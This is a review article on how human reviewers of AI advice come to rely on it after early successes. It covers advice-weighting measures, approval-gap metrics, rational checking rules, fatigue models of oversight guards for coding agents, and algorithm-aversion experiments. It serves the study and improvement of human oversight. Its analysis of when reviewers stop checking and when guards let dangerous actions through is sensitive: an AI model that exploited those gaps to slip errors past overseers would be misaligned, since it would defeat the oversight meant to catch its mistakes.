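# How reviewers' reliance on AI advice changes after early successes, and what it means for human oversight

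## Advice taking, reliance and the human reviewer's job

Reliance on AI advice is the degree to which people act on what an AI system recommends. Psychologists studied the same behaviour between people, calling it advice taking, long before people could consult language models. Reliance matters for AI safety because many plans for keeping AI systems in check end with a person reviewing the system's work and accepting or rejecting it, as when a doctor confirms a suggested diagnosis or a programmer merges generated code.

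Human reviewers of AI advice usually see the AI succeed many times before they see it fail. A long run of correct advice is real evidence that the AI is good, so relying on it more may be sensible. But the same run can also teach reviewers to stop checking, and they then accept wrong advice when it comes. These two responses look much alike to an observer, so whether a study can distinguish them depends largely on what researchers measure.

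### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence on advice comes from a design called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, as judge, first estimates an unknown quantity alone, then sees an estimate from an adviser (another person, a group or an algorithm), and then gives a final estimate. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) describe a typical case in which undergraduates guessed the dates of 15 historical events, saw someone else's guess for each, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for each estimate that was more accurate than average.

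The first estimate does most of the work in this design. Without it, an experimenter who sees a final answer close to the advice cannot tell whether the judge moved there or stood there all along. With it, the experimenter can compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

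Suppose a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110. The judge has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first estimate, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it.

People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% toward those with neutral descriptions and 48% toward those whose descriptions suggested good advice. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the judge, which Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out in detail in *The effectiveness of imperfect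 weighting in advice taking*. For reviewers of AI, the source of the adviser's reputation matters more. In most of these experiments, Bailey and colleagues note, judges learned about the adviser's quality from a description rather than by watching the adviser succeed and fail, as a working reviewer does.

The average weight people give to advice also varies with the setting. Løhre and Halkjelsvik coded five seasons of a Norwegian television game show in which contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner and could ask family, celebrities or their home town for an estimate. The 49 contestants gave advice a mean weight of 0.58. The data are observational, and contestants chose when to ask, but the result suggests that people do not always underweight advice.

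An average weight can also mislead because few judges behave like the average. Weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. On the game show, contestants rejected the advice completely in 12% of cases, adopted it completely in 22% and roughly averaged it with their own estimate in another 22%. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite for comparison, complete rejection was far more common (25% to 60%) and complete adoption rarer (2% to 13%). If the mean weight rises after a run of hits, everyone may be moving a little further toward the advice, or a few more people may have begun to copy it outright. We can't tell which from the mean alone, and the second possibility is much more worrying for oversight.

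### Where the measure fails

If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Løhre and Halkjelsvik had to drop three of their 147 cases for this reason. If the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small revision can produce a large weight. A judge who says 100, hears 102 and ends at 105 gets a weight of 2.5. Researchers commonly set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as Løhre and Halkjelsvik did with ten observations.

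One way to avoid the unstable ratios is to fit a single weight to many judgments at once. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this for 69 university students who played city managers and forecast such things as the number of applications to a grant programme. The fitted weight is the value that best predicts the final forecasts when applied to everyone, so a case in which the initial forecast and the advice are almost the same barely affects it. For advice labelled as coming from a municipal AI system, the weight was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.79. This estimate is more stable, but it hides differences between individuals. A pooled weight of 0.65 could mean that participants compromised between their own forecasts and the advice, or that some copied the advice and others ignored it.

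Advice can also influence people without moving their estimates, and neither trimming nor pooling deals with this deeper problem. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students for the airline distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by shifting each student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time, which counts as giving the advice zero weight, yet this was also when their confidence rose most. The gain in confidence disappeared once the advice differed from the first estimate by more than about 35 to 40%. A second experiment, on the calorie content of foods, showed the same pattern. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, likewise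 found that agreement from a high-quality adviser barely changes people's best guess but makes them significantly surer of it, and people tend to be too sure to begin with.

During a long run of success, a reliable AI and a competent reviewer will mostly agree. Weight of advice captures little or nothing on the trials where they agree, even though the reviewer may be growing steadily more confident in both the AI and their own judgment.

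### Decisions without a middle

A reviewer who must approve or reject cannot move partway toward the advice, so experiments on yes-or-no tasks keep the three steps of the judge-advisor design but measure influence differently. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read the prediction and explanation of one or more AI advisers that were each right in 70% of cases, and then did both again. A change in confidence can reveal the advice's influence even when the answer stays the same.

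The simplest measure for such tasks is the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and it is most informative when calculated only over cases where the two answers initially differed. If a reviewer's first answer matches the AI's in 80 of 100 cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the other 20, final agreement is 90% and the switch fraction among disagreements is 50%. A colleague who initially matched the AI in 90 cases and never switched would also have 90% final agreement, but a switch fraction of zero.

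Neither fraction registers whether the advice was any good. That takes a further distinction, and an older confusion gets in its way.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get it wrong

Trust is a belief or feeling that an adviser is dependable, while reliance is acting on the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and they measure reliance by observing what people do. People can rely on a system without trusting it much, or trust it without relying on it. A reviewer with a long queue may approve work from a system she doesn't much trust because she has no time to check it. Another may express great trust in a system whose answers match his opinions, though he has never needed its help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human-AI decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not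 reveal whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

An experiment can still test for a link between trust and reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one such test, in which researchers ask people after each problem how much they trust the assistant, then see whether the answer predicts how often people switch to its recommendation on the next problem where they disagree with it. This is a better design than a single questionnaire at the end because it allows for changes in both trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies compute reliance as a fixed quantity, and they describe its development over time as under-explored.

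Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Public worry centres on over-reliance, but under-reliance can also cause harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Ideally, reviewers would be able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

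Researchers don't fully agree on how to count over-reliance. In a yes-or-no task, the reviewer's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten use a newer scheme that considers only cases where the first answer and the advice differed, on the grounds that a person who had already reached the same wrong answer did not rely on the AI. The newer scheme is better for measuring whether the AI changed someone's mind. The older one seems more relevant to oversight, since a faulty piece of work does the same damage whether the reviewer was swayed by the AI's advice or had already made the same mistake.

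### Three reviewer jobs in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. People need this help because a model can produce a long proof or a large change to a program far faster than anyone can go through it. Experiments are needed to show whether the help makes human verdicts more accurate. The methods give the reviewer different jobs, and the judge-advisor design fits some better than others.

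**Rating answers with an AI critique.** One model answers a question, and a critic (the same model or another) writes a critique listing the answer's flaws. The reviewer reads both and scores the answer, and developers may then use the score to train the model. Here the critique is the advice. If the reviewer would have given the answer 8 out of 10, the critic proposes 4 and the reviewer settles on 5, the weight of advice is 0.75. The critic can err by objecting to something correct or by missing a flaw. Missed flaws are probably harder to guard against, because after a run of good critiques a reviewer may assume that whatever the critic doesn't mention is fine.

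**Judging a debate between models.** Two models defend rival answers and attack each other's arguments, and the reviewer picks a winner. Debate is meant to make false claims easier to catch, since an opposing model may expose them more easily than a human could find them unaided. The reviewer cannot defer to the AI, because the two models contradict each other. Past success could still affect the reviewer's judgment indirectly. For example, a reviewer who has seen the side with more quotations win many times might start counting quotations instead of reading them.

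**Approving an agent's actions or code.** An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of steps, such as running commands and editing files. It may ask for permission before a risky step or submit a finished change for review, and a person then approves or rejects the step or change. This job resembles the laboratory studies least. The reviewer normally sees the agent's proposal before deciding what it should be, so there is no first estimate to compare with the final decision. By contrast, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 used novices as participants. Code is also seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people may accept some parts of a language model's output and reject others over many rounds of revision, so there is no single moment at which to record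 acceptance.

### What counts as rubber-stamping

For all three jobs the worry is that the human check becomes a formality. A reviewer is rubber-stamping when he or she approves work at nearly the same rate whether it is right or wrong. The quantity to look at is therefore a gap:

approval gap = share of right work approved − share of wrong work approved

The gap is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer and zero for one whose decisions are unrelated to the quality of the work. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and rejects, complements the gap, but on its own it is misleadingly high for a reviewer who rejects everything.

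The table gives three invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 items. Ana and Ben review the same AI, which gets 40 of the 1,000 wrong. Chloe reviews a better one, which gets 10 wrong.

| Reviewer | Right work approved | Wrong work approved | Overall approval | Approval gap | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 942 of 960 (98%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 95% | 78 points | 80% |
| Ben | 912 of 960 (95%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 95% | 0 points | 5% |
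| Chloe | 988 of 990 (99.8%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 98.9% | 90 points | 90% |

Ana and Ben have the same approval rate, but Ana stops four in five errors, while Ben rejects good and bad work indiscriminately. Chloe approves more than either of them and is the best checker of the three. Approval rates barely reflect how well Ana and Ben catch errors, because errors make up only 4% of the work they see. Going from catching every error to catching none would raise their approval rates by only four points. As the AI improves, a manager can learn less about a reviewer from the approval rate.

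A gap near zero also doesn't show what caused it. Ben may have stopped reading, or he may read every line and be unable to recognise these errors. The first would be automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable. A reminder to pay attention might help with complacency, but it would not help him recognise the errors.

The gap is hard to measure because a log of approvals doesn't show which items were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing how often people rely on a model with how often it is correct, in controlled studies where the experimenter has planted known errors. Without planted errors, a reviewer who checks 2,000 items from an AI that errs once in a thousand will see only about two errors, which is too few to estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches.

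## What a rational reviewer would do, and why checking can stop

Judging whether a reviewer relies too much on an AI requires a benchmark for how much reliance is justified. Statistics and decision theory supply one. It shows that a reviewer who reasons sensibly at every step can still stop checking an AI that needs checking, though it does not describe how people behave.

### The best weight for advice

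Take a judge who estimates 100 and then hears an adviser say 140. Suppose both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to run high or low, and that their errors are independent. For normally distributed errors, Bednarik and Schultze derive the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate:

best weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

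Error variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth. If the judge and the adviser have equal error variances, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is 0.5. If the judge's variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the best weight is 0.75, so a judge who estimated 100 should move to 130 when the adviser's estimate is 140. The combined estimate then has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the adviser's alone, so the judge shouldn't discard their own estimate even when the adviser is much better.

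The formula still works well when the judge makes fairly large mistakes about the adviser's accuracy. If this judge wrongly thinks she and the adviser are equally accurate, she uses a weight of 0.5 and gets an error variance of 1. If she wrongly thinks the adviser is nine times as accurate as she is, she uses 0.9 and gets 0.84. Both are far lower than the 3 she would get alone.

Bednarik and Schultze calculate that someone who always either averages two estimates or picks one should average them until one seems three times as accurate as the other, then take the better one. A run of accurate advice could therefore move a sensible reviewer's weight on the AI's advice from 0.5 straight to 1.

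Independence is the assumption that fits AI review least well, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first has no separate estimate to combine with it.

### Learning from hits and misses

The formula also takes the adviser's accuracy as known, whereas a reviewer has to infer it from a record. In the simplest model, the AI has the same unknown probability of being right on every item, and the reviewer starts out treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1,1) distribution. After some hits and misses, the accuracy that the reviewer should expect on the next item is

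expected accuracy = (hits + 1) / (hits + misses + 2)

The starting belief has the same effect as having already seen one hit and one miss. After 20 straight hits, expected accuracy is 21/22, or about 95.5%. One miss then lowers it to 21/23, or about 91.3%. The expected chance of error, which is what matters when deciding whether to check, nearly doubles from 1/22 to 2/23, even though expected accuracy falls by only about four points.

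*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses a more general version that also accounts for what people hear about an AI beforehand. It treats a stated reliability as some number of imaginary verdicts. Someone who hears that the AI is 99% reliable, and weights that claim as 100 verdicts, expects 99.2% accuracy after 20 hits and still expects 98.3% if the next verdict is a miss.

The order of hits and misses does not matter, because these formulas use only the counts. If accuracy is fixed at some value *p*, every sequence of 20 hits and one miss has the same probability, *p*²⁰ × (1 − *p*). A reviewer who sees the miss first has an expected accuracy of 1/3 at that point, but after the 20 hits she reaches 21/23, the same as a reviewer who saw those results in any other order. People do depart from this benchmark in experiments, but a reviewer for whom order matters is not necessarily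 making a mistake, because she may think that the AI's reliability can change.

Suppose a reviewer reduces the weight of all past observations by a tenth each time a new one arrives, but keeps the imaginary hit and miss at full weight. Expected accuracy is then 81.7% after 20 hits followed by a miss, but 89.7% after a miss followed by 20 hits. Giving recent results more weight makes sense if a recent miss might be the first sign of a faulty update, while an old one might come from a version no longer in use.

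### When a check is worth its cost

Knowing the likely error rate doesn't yet tell the reviewer whether to check. Checking takes time, and it doesn't always find the error. Looking only at the item in hand, a reviewer should check when

chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose a check finds an error with probability 0.8, an uncaught error means a loss of 100, and each check means a loss of 5. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 5/80, or one in 16. Under the Beta(1,1) model, the chance of error reaches one in 16 after 14 straight hits, and the reviewer is indifferent. After 15 it is one in 17, so the expected benefit of a check is about 4.7, which is less than 5, and the reviewer stops checking. A miss before then postpones the stopping point by 16 items.

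In this rule, the chance that the reviewer finds an error matters as much as the chance that there is one. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fitted a model of AI-assisted work to one clinician's records for 38 cases, read with and without AI help. The fit implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This figure illustrates a method and is not an estimate for clinicians in general. With a chance of finding errors that low, and the loss and cost above, checking would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

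Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which a reviewer is more likely to find an error the longer she looks. In his example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600. Checking saves time overall when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true error rate shortens her checks as the AI improves, by just enough that the faulty share of the drafts she passes stays at 0.85%. A better AI therefore saves time without lowering that share, until its errors become so rare that she stops checking. The exact constancy depends on Lijo's assumptions about searching, but the example shows that shorter checks can be a sound response to a better AI.

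### Why the reviewer may never find out

Fifteen checks that found no error are weak evidence for stopping. A reviewer who began with the Beta(1,1) belief should still see a 36% chance that the AI's true error rate is above one in 16, the level above which checking is worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, the reviewer would need 47 checks that found no error, assuming none were overlooked. The number needed is roughly three divided by the break-even error rate, so Lijo's stricter example requires 352.

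Consider what happens with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. Each check costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 8, so the reviewer ought to keep going. Yet about 21% of reviewers who follow the rule will see 15 hits at the start and stop. Others will see a miss, carry on, and stop after a later lucky stretch. In all, about 35% stop sooner or later. (This assumes that the truth about every checked item eventually comes out. If reviewers count each clean check as a hit, although checks overlook a fifth of the errors, the figure rises to about 60%.)

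Once reviewers stop checking, they no longer see evidence of the AI's misses, so their estimate of how good it is stays where it was when they stopped. A reviewer whose early luck was bad thinks the AI is worse than it is, but keeps checking and finds out. The false beliefs that survive are therefore mostly too favourable to the AI.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse a closely related problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* Their decision-maker supervises a machine that recommends, for example, whether to perform a biopsy, and she learns whether the machine was right only if she acts. Under some conditions she never makes up her mind about the machine, regularly overruling it without ever rejecting it altogether. She can also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better than she is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) connects this to the selective-labels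 problem in statistics, in which outcomes are visible only for the cases where people made a particular decision. Using the system more does not fix this, because the same kinds of outcomes are missing from the new cases.

A far-sighted reviewer would keep checking beyond 15 hits, because each check also informs later decisions, but she may still stop with a wrong estimate of how often the AI errs. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a person who follows the Gittins index strategy, a rule that counts what each trial teaches as part of its value. Facing an unlikely bad outcome, this person either experiments forever and learns its true probability, or stops and overestimates it. Stopping ends that person's exposure to the risk, but a reviewer who stops checking remains exposed, so any error left in her estimate should be an underestimate.

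The trap is weaker when errors become apparent without checking. If a program crashes on its first run, the reviewer learns of the error even if she never read the code, but a subtle security hole may go unnoticed for years.

### Changed belief, reduced attention and habit

The reviewer discussed so far checks less because she has come to believe the AI is more reliable. Reviewers can also check less because their attention fades or approving has become a habit. The three causes may look identical in a log of approvals, but they predict different behaviour once a reviewer sees the AI fail.

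If belief explains why checking stopped, a visible miss should lower the reviewer's stated estimate of the AI, and she should resume checking if the new chance of error is above the break-even level. In the running example, a miss straight after 15 hits raises the chance of error to 2/18, or 11%, so the reviewer checks again and stops after 15 more clean items. But if she has learned of 30 or more hits, perhaps because someone else reports the outcomes to her, the chance of error stays below the break-even level of one in 16 even after the miss, and she should keep approving without checking. A weak reaction to a first failure therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is irrational.

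A reviewer whose attention has dropped still opens the item and means to check it, but she notices less. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research finding that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours while watching for rare, unpredictable signals. In terms of the checking rule, her chance of finding an error falls, while her belief about the AI may stay the same. After a miss, her attention should recover briefly and then fade with time on the task, even if she says she now trusts the AI less. A break should also help, although it supplies no new evidence about the AI.

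Habits form when people repeat an action in a stable context, and they can persist after the action's consequences change (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026, *The evaluation of devaluation*). A reviewer with a habit of clicking "approve" would probably keep doing so after the AI makes a mistake, even if she trusts the AI less and agrees that checking is now worthwhile. If habits depend on a stable context, changing the screen or the routine might interrupt the clicking when a warning would not.

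The evidence that repetition alone produces such habits is weaker in people than in rats. Overtraining reliably makes rats insensitive to a change in the value of a reward, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for another standard test, which reverses the link between action and reward so that responding prevents the reward. Laboratory training is short compared with months of approving code, so these failures don't rule out habit, but they make it unwise to call a reviewer's behaviour a habit merely because it is frequent and quick. Someone who keeps approving after a miss may just think, perhaps correctly, that one miss in several hundred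 items changes little.

The routes can also reinforce each other. Trattner's theory holds that people stay able to judge claims mainly by checking them themselves, and that reading a correct explanation without checking helps much less. If so, a reviewer who stops checking because her beliefs changed gradually gets worse at finding errors. Suppose disuse halves her chance of finding one, from 0.8 to 0.4. The break-even chance of error then doubles to 12.5%, so the miss that raises her estimate of the chance of error to 11% is no longer enough to restart checking. So far, Trattner's evidence for this mechanism comes only from simulations.

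### How far the rational case holds

Calling someone complacent also requires a benchmark, because definitions generally require monitoring to fall below some normative rate, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* computes such a benchmark for how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing others. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to the checking rule above. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But those people became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

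The checking rule makes its own assumptions, and the case for stopping after a run of hits is only as good as they are.

One assumption is that the AI stays the same. A developer can update a model or change its instructions without the reviewer noticing, and the old record then describes a different system. In the running example, a reviewer who discounts past results by a tenth per item never stops checking, because her evidence never amounts to more than ten recent hits and the chance of error stays at one in 12 or above. A reviewer who discounts by a twentieth pauses after 24 straight hits, but her old evidence keeps losing weight while she isn't checking, so she soon checks again. Over a long run without errors, she would check about seven items in ten. Stopping for good makes sense only if the reviewer is confident that the AI won't change.

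Another assumption is that the next item resembles the last ones. Suppose 90% of items are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are unusual, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 3.9%, below the break-even level, and a reviewer has about a 55% chance of seeing 15 correct items in a row. If she keeps one record for all items, she then stops checking. Yet each check on an unusual item costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 24. A rational reviewer would keep a separate record for each kind of work, if she could tell the kinds apart. People may not do this on their own. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice as tasks became harder, even where the AI was less accurate.

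Rare but costly errors are the hardest case. If an AI errs once in 1,000 items and an uncaught error costs 10,000 instead of 100, the expected benefit of a check is 8, so checking every item is still worthwhile. A reviewer starting from a Beta(1,1) prior would need to see 1,599 correct items in a row to justify stopping. But about 61% of reviewers will have seen no errors after 500 items, and they could easily conclude that there are none to find. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of failure, according to work cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering*.

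In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of visible working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has to deal with the extra errors. A reviewer who believes it errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should lean towards checking. Lijo also tested the prediction in an experiment that used an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when it was given the true rate.

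A good record therefore justifies reducing checks more often than stopping them. Even with the running example's modest loss of 100, checking one item in 20 at random would cost only 0.25 per item. If the AI errs 10% of the time, these checks would catch an error about once every 250 items.

### What models of limited attention add

The reviewer in these calculations works alone, never tires and bears the full loss from an error. Several recent models drop those assumptions. Their results come from equations the researchers chose to describe the reviewer's behaviour, not from studies of people.

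In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Success and failure matter more to the institution than to her, so she may rationally skip a check that the institution would want. In the running example, if an uncaught error costs the institution 100 and the reviewer bears only 40 of that loss, she stops checking after five hits instead of 15. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that skimming code changes becomes rational once a missed defect seems remote, even for someone who intends to be careful.

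Small differences in checking ability can also abruptly change what the worker in Huang and colleagues' model does, from working by hand to delegating, or from delegating without a check to delegating with one. A more capable AI can make outcomes worse for the institution by leading weak checkers to delegate. A tight time budget can also make outcomes worse, as can slightly overestimating the AI's success rate (believing it is 70% when it is 65%). The model does not include learning, so it cannot show how a run of successes would create that overestimate.

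Fatigue changes the calculation because each check makes the next one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard, a program that scores the actions a coding agent proposes and either allows them or escalates them to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. Turan ran 125 deliberately difficult actions through the guard at different thresholds, with these results:

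| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two-thirds or three-quarters. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to human data. The high failure rates also reflect a weak guard and a hard set of actions. The useful part is the idea that a reviewer tires as the workload grows, which gives a reason to limit how much one person reviews. Turan borrows this idea from FALCON, an earlier model by Zhang and colleagues. He takes the idea of assigning cases under a limit on each expert's capacity from DeCCaF, by Alves and colleagues, which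 keeps each expert's error rate constant.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates a group of 400 agents who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify it. Verifying reveals how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism, so Biswas builds a version of the trap into the rules. With a poor AI, average trust ends slightly lower when agents observe its quality by verifying (0.497) than when they don't (0.534).

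Watching colleagues has a much larger effect. In Biswas's simulation, accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive to an agent when its neighbours have just done the same. As this influence grows from nothing to its strongest setting, the share of choices in which agents verify falls from 29% to 0.2%. An index of over-reliance, which weights unchecked acceptance by how wrong the answer was, rises from 0.30 to 0.52. When agents start out verifying 4% of the time, making checks easier raises that share only to 12%, while making colleagues' checks highly visible raises it to 100%. The simulation holds the AI's quality constant and assumes the strength of peer influence. Verification declines smoothly as that influence grows, without the sudden switches that Huang and colleagues derive, partly because the agents differ from one another. Biswas expects a gradual decline to be harder to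 notice in a real workplace.

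## Experiments on how people weight an adviser after hits and misses

Several experiments have measured how people respond to an adviser's hits and misses, mostly by telling participants the right answer after each piece of advice. Some suggest that a miss reduces an adviser's influence more than a hit increases it. This seems at first to conflict with the worry that reviewers gradually come to rely on AI too much.

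### Discounting and reputation

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), an influential early source, Yaniv and Kleinberger measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People discounted advice, giving it less weight than their own opinion. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them asymmetrically, which suggests that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

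Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, adds that participants in the earlier work noticed whether advice was good or poor but discounted both. In his own first study, 30 undergraduates dated historical events and gave a randomly drawn student's guess a mean weight of 0.27. Since the advisers were much like the judges, a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible, but 28 of the 30 gave less than that on average. Yaniv never told them the correct answers, so they can't have been reacting to misses. He argues that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's.

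A reviewer who starts by discounting a good AI's advice, giving it too little weight, can rely on it more and more for some time before she relies on it too much.

A rational reviewer's opinion would also change asymmetrically. Under the Beta(1,1) model, a miss after 20 straight hits lowers expected accuracy about 21 times as much as another hit would raise it, and the reviewer then needs 21 more hits to make up the loss. So the fact that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain doesn't prove bias. To prove it, a study would have to compare people's reactions with a benchmark like this one, or show that their choices lose them money.

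### People who see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would choose between a model's forecasts and their own in ways that cost them money. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

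People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the largest study, 1,036 people recruited online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the data from that study, gives the counts:

| Results participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model | Share |
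|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of participants who bet on it from 57% to 43%. Seeing the results of their own forecasts, which were nearly twice as far from the truth as the model's, made no significant difference. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

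Losing confidence in the model after seeing its results was reasonable, because it was often wrong. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so only about 18% of them were close enough to count as hits. The control group guessed 47%, while people who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was closer but still too high.

Their choices are harder to defend. In the airline study, 58% of people who had seen both forecasters bet on themselves, even though on average they expected the model to be off by 6.5 ranks and themselves by 8.3. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human. People seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would hand the task over.

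Participants in these studies also had to rely on the adviser fully or not at all, whereas a reviewer who sees an AI make a mistake can keep using it and check its work more carefully.

### Replications and equal mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the airline study, with 1,036 people, as a replication to make sure that the result of a smaller version was not due to chance, because some similar studies before the smaller one had given weaker results. Their paper is well known, but Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* that few experiments have repeated its dynamic setting, in which people first watch a forecaster perform and then decide whether to use it.

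Among the related experiments that Gill and colleagues review, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after a round of poor advice, people reduced the weight they gave an algorithm considerably more than the weight they gave a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) reported a similar difference in financial forecasting. Six other studies found that people relied more on algorithms after seeing them predict accurately. These findings are compatible, since people could reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person after each miss and still rely on it more after its hits.

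Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the term "algorithm aversion" is used. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice, and reports rates of 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at the United States Military Academy. The paper acknowledges that people may reject correct advice because they are confident in their first answer rather than because they distrust the algorithm. These high rates therefore measure under-reliance, not how people respond to a miss.

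Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human. In their first study, 594 people read about a test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When the description presented humans as the usual decision-makers, participants rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure at 4.23. However, the participants had nothing at stake and did not have to decide how much weight to give the next piece of advice.

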